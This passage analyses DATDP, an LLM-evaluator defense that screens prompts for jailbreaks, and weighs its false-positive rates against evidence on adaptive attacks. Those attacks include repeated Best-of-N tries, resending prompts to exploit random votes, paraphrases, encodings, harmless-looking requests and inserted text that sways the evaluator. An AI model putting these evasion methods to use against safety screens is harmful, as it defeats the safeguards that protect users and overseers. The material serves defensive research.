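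Models trained to screen prompts can have the same trouble with altered text. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) matched harmful Russian prompts with harmless ones on related subjects, such as drugs and pharmacology, and altered both. Their small classifier wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless requests in normal spelling and about 13% of the altered ones. The error rate was highest, at 26.2%, for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Testing DATDP on similar pairs would show how much of its success comes from recognizing harmful requests and how much from recognizing strange spelling.

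The highest rates of blocking harmless content come from a setting less similar to DATDP's. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested screens that monitor debates between several models. A general-purpose model prompted as a judge blocked between 17% and 54% of harmless debates, depending on the benchmark. On coding problems it blocked 51%, which cut accuracy by 24 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B, a model trained for safety screening, blocked none.

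The wording of the instructions also affects accuracy. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a three-sentence instruction with a longer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. A change in wording that helps one evaluator may therefore hurt another, and DATDP's results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B may not hold for newer models.

### What a small error rate does at scale

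Harmful prompts are rare on most public chatbots, so even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocked prompts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of a million prompts are harmful and the evaluator blocks them all. At Llama's measured false positive rate of 0.4%, it would also block about 4,000 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so about four out of five blocked prompts would be harmless.

In general, if h is the share of prompts that are harmful, t the share of those that the system blocks and f the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

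ht / (ht + (1 − h)f)

The table keeps h at one in 1,000 and t at 100%.

| False positive rate | Wrongful blocks per million prompts | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 67% |
| 0.4% (Llama, measured) | 4,000 | 20% |
| 2.21% (Llama, top of the interval) | 22,100 | 4% |
| 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Mariaccia and colleagues' test) | 61,900 | 2% |

Raising t would hardly help, because it is already close to 100%. For at least half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about 0.1% or lower. The 250 normal prompts are too few to establish a rate that low. It would take about 3,700, with none wrongly blocked, to bring the top of the 95% interval down to 0.1%.

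Anthropic's experience suggests such rates are achievable, at least for a narrow set of topics. The weapons classifiers that Sharma and colleagues first gave to testers were hard to break but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made them impractical. A later version, which screened for chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations. The newer system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so its false positive rate must have been about that or less. DATDP screens for anything dangerous, so it has many more chances to block a legitimate question.

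An operator can also choose the evaluator's instructions to limit both missed attacks and blocked harmless prompts. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) set a ceiling on the share of attacks a screen may miss, generate many versions of its instructions and test them on labeled prompts. They keep only the versions that meet the ceiling with high statistical confidence, then pick the one that blocks the fewest harmless prompts. DATDP's developers could do the same, but they would need a much larger and harder set of harmless prompts to choose well.

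## Attackers who keep trying or adapt to the evaluator

The harmful prompts in DATDP's tests were HarmBench requests, either plain or scrambled at random. The successful ones had worked against models with no evaluator, and none came from an attack on DATDP itself. A real attacker would send prompts to the defended system, see which ones get through, and then keep trying or change tactics. An adaptive attack is one designed, or found by searching, to beat a particular defense.

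Armstrong and colleagues said in their forum post that they hoped DATDP would help against "strong adaptive attacks", but they reported no test of one, and no later test is known. Zhang and colleagues cited DATDP but attacked other defenses. The evidence therefore has to come from DATDP's block rates and tests of similar screens.

### Is BoN 500 times harder?

Armstrong and colleagues treat the evaluator as an extra layer that blocks a constant share of augmented prompts, about 99.7%, and estimate that it makes BoN about 500 times harder. Blocking 99.7% would make BoN about 330 times harder. A factor of 500 matches a block rate of 99.8%, which is Llama's rate on successful jailbreaks in the replication. Armstrong and colleagues also expect the evaluator to leave the exponent of BoN's scaling curve unchanged, while Hughes expected input classifiers to change it significantly.

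Suppose 0.2% of working jailbreaks get past the evaluator, whatever they request. Then 10,000 tries at the defended system give an attacker about the same chance of success as 20 tries at an undefended one. A curve through BoN's two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000) puts that chance at about 25%. The attacker would need 50,000 tries per request to reach 41% and five million to reach 78%. That is a big improvement, but a 25% success rate is much higher than a reader might expect from "99.8% blocked".

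This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a leak measured on Llama with a curve measured on Claude and extends that curve well below N = 100. Neither evaluator missed any of the 1,045 published jailbreaks, so the real leak for those models could be close to zero. With a leak of 0.35%, the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives 35 effective tries and a success rate of about 30%.

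The replication allows a more direct estimate. The researchers screened only 1,000 of the 26,946 prompts that had jailbroken Llama. If the Llama evaluator misses 0.2% of all 26,946, about 54 would get through (confidence interval roughly 5 to 194). Those 54 would come from 795,000 tries, or about one in 15,000.

The severity of the 54 leaks depends on how many different requests they came from. The attack made 5,000 tries at each of 159 requests, so its success rate would be under 1% if all the leaks came from one request and 34% if each came from a different one.

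The leaks are probably concentrated in a few requests. Claude's seven misses on scrambled prompts involved only four requests, which would almost never happen if every request were equally likely to leak. In an extreme case, one request in 100 might leak 20% of its jailbreaks and the others none. The average would still be 0.2%, but the 500-times estimate would be wrong for every request, because BoN would be only five times harder on the one that leaks and would never work on the other 99.

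An operator could also make long attacks harder by limiting how many blocked prompts each user can send. DATDP has no such limit because it judges each prompt on its own. But someone who needs thousands of tries at one request should be fairly easy to notice, unless they spread the tries over many accounts.

### Success per try and success per request

A defense can stop nearly every try and still let through harmful answers to many requests. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, a defense that instructs the responding model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering it. They tried each of 100 HarmBench requests 100 times, written in a code-like form instead of with scrambled spelling. On Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, SAGE stopped 99.8% of the tries, but the 20 or so that succeeded were spread over 12 requests. Llama Guard 3-8B stopped only 95.6%, yet the roughly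 440 tries that got past it produced harmful answers to only 10 requests.

SAGE's 99.8% is a share of all tries, including those that would have failed without a defense, while DATDP's 99.8% is a share of only the prompts that had already worked. About half of the tries worked on Gemma with no defense, so by DATDP's measure SAGE let through roughly 0.4%, twice as much as the Llama evaluator. Most of the answers that got past SAGE were not very useful. In a related run, 15 requests got past SAGE on Gemma, but only one drew specific, usable details.

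SAGE did much better against the scrambled spelling of ordinary BoN, which succeeded on three requests with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B. So a defense can do well against ordinary BoN and still fail when the attacker disguises requests differently, even with the same number of tries.

Zhang and colleagues blame SAGE's weakness partly on the fact that it checks and answers a request in a single reply, so each try gives the attacker a new verdict as well as a new answer. When they set the responding model's temperature to zero, SAGE's losses on Gemma fell from 12 requests to none, while losses with no defense fell only from 97 to 74. SelfDefend, which asks a separate model whether the request is harmful and always runs that model at temperature zero, saw its losses on Gemma fall only from 21 to 17.

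SelfDefend's results depended much less than SAGE's on which model it protected, though it was not always the stronger defense. At the normal temperature, SelfDefend failed on 18 to 21 requests for each of four models, while SAGE failed on 12 to 59. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening with a separate call that always returns the same verdict for the same prompt. They did not measure how much delay or how many false positives this would add.

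DATDP follows half of this advice. Its evaluator makes separate calls, so the verdict doesn't depend on the responding model. But those calls are partly random, so an attacker can resend a blocked prompt and hope the vote lets it through. The table shows the chance that a prompt gets past the evaluator at least once, assuming all calls are independent.

| Chance of a yes on each call | k | Sent once | Sent 10 times | Sent 100 times |
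|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 19% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 5% | 43% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7% | 7% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 25 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.003% |

A larger k therefore matters more against a persistent attacker than you would expect from the single-try block rates, at least for prompts the evaluator usually flags. The attacker also needs the responding model to give a harmful answer on the same try, so the actual success rate would be lower.

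An operator could prevent this by storing each verdict and reusing it when the same prompt returns, but a stored verdict wouldn't apply to a new scrambling, which is a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce altered versions to a common form by standardizing characters, capitals and spacing, but all 100 versions of each request still differed from one another.

### Repeated tries against other screens

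Attackers may succeed more often by paraphrasing a request than by scrambling its spelling. When Llama Guard was protecting Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 16 of 100 requests with scrambled spelling and 52 with paraphrases. DATDP wasn't tested on paraphrases. A general-purpose evaluator might handle them better than Llama Guard does, but paraphrases would also lack the strange look that seems to help DATDP catch BoN prompts.

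Jawad and colleagues ran a BoN-style test against a screen more like DATDP's, a general-purpose model with written instructions. GPT-4o-mini had to spot malicious instructions hidden in ordinary documents, and the attacker sent up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 documents. With instructions that one automatic method had tuned for average accuracy, the screen missed 37% of malicious documents in a standard test, where it saw each one once. When the attacker could send altered versions, 80% of the documents had at least one version get through within 40 tries. With another method's instructions, the screen missed 33% in the standard test, and 80% of the documents had a version get through within 100 tries.

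Instructions chosen to keep missed attacks under 10% held up far better, with at most 7% of the documents getting through in 100 tries, but they let through only 58% of harmless documents in the standard test. So DATDP's very low false positive rate on easy prompts doesn't show that its evaluator could withstand this kind of attack without blocking many more harmless prompts.

The test differs from BoN against DATDP in several ways. It had no responding model, so it counted any version that got past the screen as a success, even if the alterations had made it useless. The variants also included changes besides scrambled spelling, and the screen gave a single one-word verdict with no reasoning or vote. Still, the test shows that two sets of instructions with reasonable results on a single try can fail badly under repeated tries.

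### Can a prompt be clear to one model and not the other?

Armstrong and colleagues rely on a conflict between the attacker's two aims, since a prompt must be clear to the responding model but not to the evaluator. Tests by Zhang and colleagues give this some support. Llama Guard let through at least one scrambled version of 53 of the 100 requests, but far fewer requests ended in a harmful answer, probably because many of the versions that got through were too garbled to be useful. But when the code-like requests got past a screen, they nearly always drew a harmful answer.

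The conflict is weaker if the evaluator understands less than the responding model. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters on ten published attacks. One attack encodes the request in a form the responding model can decode. When the target was GPT-4o, Llama Guard caught 39% of these prompts, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught 97%. DATDP's developers present the success of Llama-3-8B as evidence that small evaluators can protect much larger models. But BoN prompts are easy for small models to read, so their tests couldn't show what happens when only the larger model can read the request.

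The instruction to look for tricks may partly make up for this, since an evaluator can flag an encoded prompt without decoding it. Xin and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a small classifier trained on jailbreaks, caught every encoded prompt. But it also flagged all the ordinary harmless prompts in the study, which makes it useless as a filter in that form.

### Requests that look harmless

The conflict disappears if a prompt is clear but doesn't look dangerous. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, tested this with a filter much like DATDP's. A general-purpose model scored each request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless), and the filter blocked those scoring below 2. The filter and the responding model were copies of the same model, and the researchers repeated the test with 11 models.

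The filter worked well against conspicuous attacks. For example, requests disguised as code succeeded 61% of the time without the filter, but it let through 2% of them on average. It let through 50% to 75% of requests in three styles that looked more like ordinary questions. GPT-5 and o3 blocked nearly all requests in two of these styles, but GPT-5 let through 73% of those in the third and o3 let through 86%.

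Xu and colleagues then developed two versions of an attack meant to make harmful requests look more normal. On average, one version got 96% of requests past the filter and drew answers judged harmful to 91% of all requests. For the other, the figures were 87% and 82%. GPT-4 judged the answers by a fairly loose standard, counting information that someone could plausibly misuse as harmful. The researchers sent each finished request to the responding model only once, so these results didn't depend on many tries.

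A filter given a description of the new attack let through only about 4% to 28% of the attack's requests, depending on the model and the test set. So an operator can adapt too, at least after learning what an attack looks like. But Xu and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless requests the revised filter would block.

This matters because some requests are ambiguous even to people. In a survey of 95 people by the same researchers, half wanted a model to answer a question about common gaslighting tactics from someone worried about being manipulated, and 13% wanted it to refuse. Someone planning to manipulate a partner could send the same text, and an evaluator couldn't distinguish the two users by voting on it more times. DATDP's evaluator looks for anything that "could be dangerous", so it might block more of these requests than Xu and colleagues' filter, but it would probably refuse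 more honest users too.

### Text aimed at the evaluator

An attacker can also write text meant to change the evaluator's verdict, as readers of the 2022 post did. DATDP's > and < markers are easy to imitate, and the published version doesn't use the random strings that Stuart_Armstrong and rgorman suggested.

Voting gives little protection here, because text that reliably misleads the evaluator will mislead it on most calls. Telling the evaluator to flag tricks probably helps more, because an instruction in the screened prompt on how to vote is itself good evidence of a trick. None of DATDP's test sets contained such text, so how well this works is unknown.

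Similar screens have been vulnerable to inserted instructions. In *BioFirewall* (2026), two open-weight models screened biological designs for danger. Inserted instructions changed their verdict from refusing or flagging a design to allowing it in 16 of 24 trials. Presenting the design differently, without inserted instructions, never caused this change. The test was small and covered a specialized task, but the models were much newer than Llama-3-8B.

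An attacker may not need access to the real evaluator to prepare an attack. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on models that choose the best of several answers. Text that researchers optimized on Llama-3-8B also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4. DATDP's instructions and Llama code are public, so an attacker could practice on a private copy, where the operator wouldn't see the blocked attempts. Publishing them also makes it easier for other researchers to find weaknesses.

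The 2022 post also proposed adding another evaluator to vet prompts before they reach the original evaluator. An attacker would then have to get past both, but the new one would process the same hostile text and might make the same mistake.

### What published attacks can and can't establish

Filters generally do well against published attacks. Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack they tried. When o3 screened both prompts and answers, fewer than 5% of harmful requests got past it in most cases. However, o3 wrongly flagged 14% of harmless prompts on similar topics.

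Like DATDP's tests, this study used attacks developed mainly against models without filters, and its budget didn't allow many tries. Results can be very different when the attacker knows about the filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against three trained detectors and 71% against a fourth. Those detectors were mostly small classifiers built to spot malicious instructions, so the figures don't directly predict how a reasoning evaluator would do, but they are a good reason not to treat a high block rate on old attacks as a measure of security against new ones.

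### Proposed additions

Armstrong and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the evaluator for its task, screening the responding model's answers, and rephrasing each prompt before the responding model receives it. They tried only screening the answers.

Fine-tuning could make a small evaluator more accurate, but it might then miss attacks unlike those in its training data. In the study by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard, which is trained for screening, was slightly more accurate than o3 on ordinary prompts and had fewer than half as many false positives, but it was much worse at catching encoded requests. Training a small evaluator to recognize more kinds of disguise might help, though the tests would need to include disguises that aren't in the training data.

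Screening answers could help most when the answer is easier to judge than the prompt. For the encoded requests to GPT-4o, Llama Guard caught 39% of the prompts but 85% of the answers, and 13% of the requests got past both checks. The gain is smaller when the prompt screen is already good. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a detection rate on one model of 93.1% when screening prompts alone and 93.9% when screening both prompts and answers.

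An attacker can try to fool the answer screen too. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that a one-sentence change to the style of a harmful answer, without changing its content, could flip the verdicts of some safety judges, including a guard model already in use. Most judges' verdicts stayed the same after most of the changes, so an operator could reduce this risk by testing evaluators before choosing one.

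Rephrasing might involve translating a prompt into another language and back, or rewriting it in a different style. This would probably remove most of the scrambling and any advantage the attacker gains from odd spelling. But it could turn a garbled request into a clear one that the responding model can answer more easily, so it would make sense for the evaluator to judge both the original and the rephrased version. Rephrasing could also change the meaning of harmless prompts, especially those that depend on exact wording, such as code or requests to edit a text.

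The closest test gives mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used their code-like requests to attack SemanticSmooth, a defense that paraphrases each prompt five times and takes a vote. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the defense cut the success rate per try from 50% to 33%. But over 100 tries, the number of requests that got through at least once fell by only two and four out of 100, respectively. On Gemma-2-9B, that number fell from 97 to 54. These results may overstate the defense's effectiveness, because its internal judge received the original, undisguised request, which a real system wouldn't have.

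### Images, speech and long conversations

Armstrong and colleagues left images and audio for future work. Llama-3-8B accepts only text, so it couldn't screen them directly. Converting speech or the words in an image to text first might work, but the attacker could then look for inputs that the converter misreads but the responding model understands. An evaluator that accepts the same kinds of input as the responding model wouldn't need the conversion, though it could still understand those inputs less well than the responding model does.

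DATDP judges one prompt at a time, so an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless alone. Xin and colleagues included an attack that gradually leads a conversation toward a harmful request, and both Llama Guard and o3 caught at least 95% of its attempts at the input stage. They attribute this to the conversation still being detectably harmful by the end. DATDP's evaluator would probably need to read the earlier messages to do the same, and each of its k calls would then take more compute as the conversation grew.
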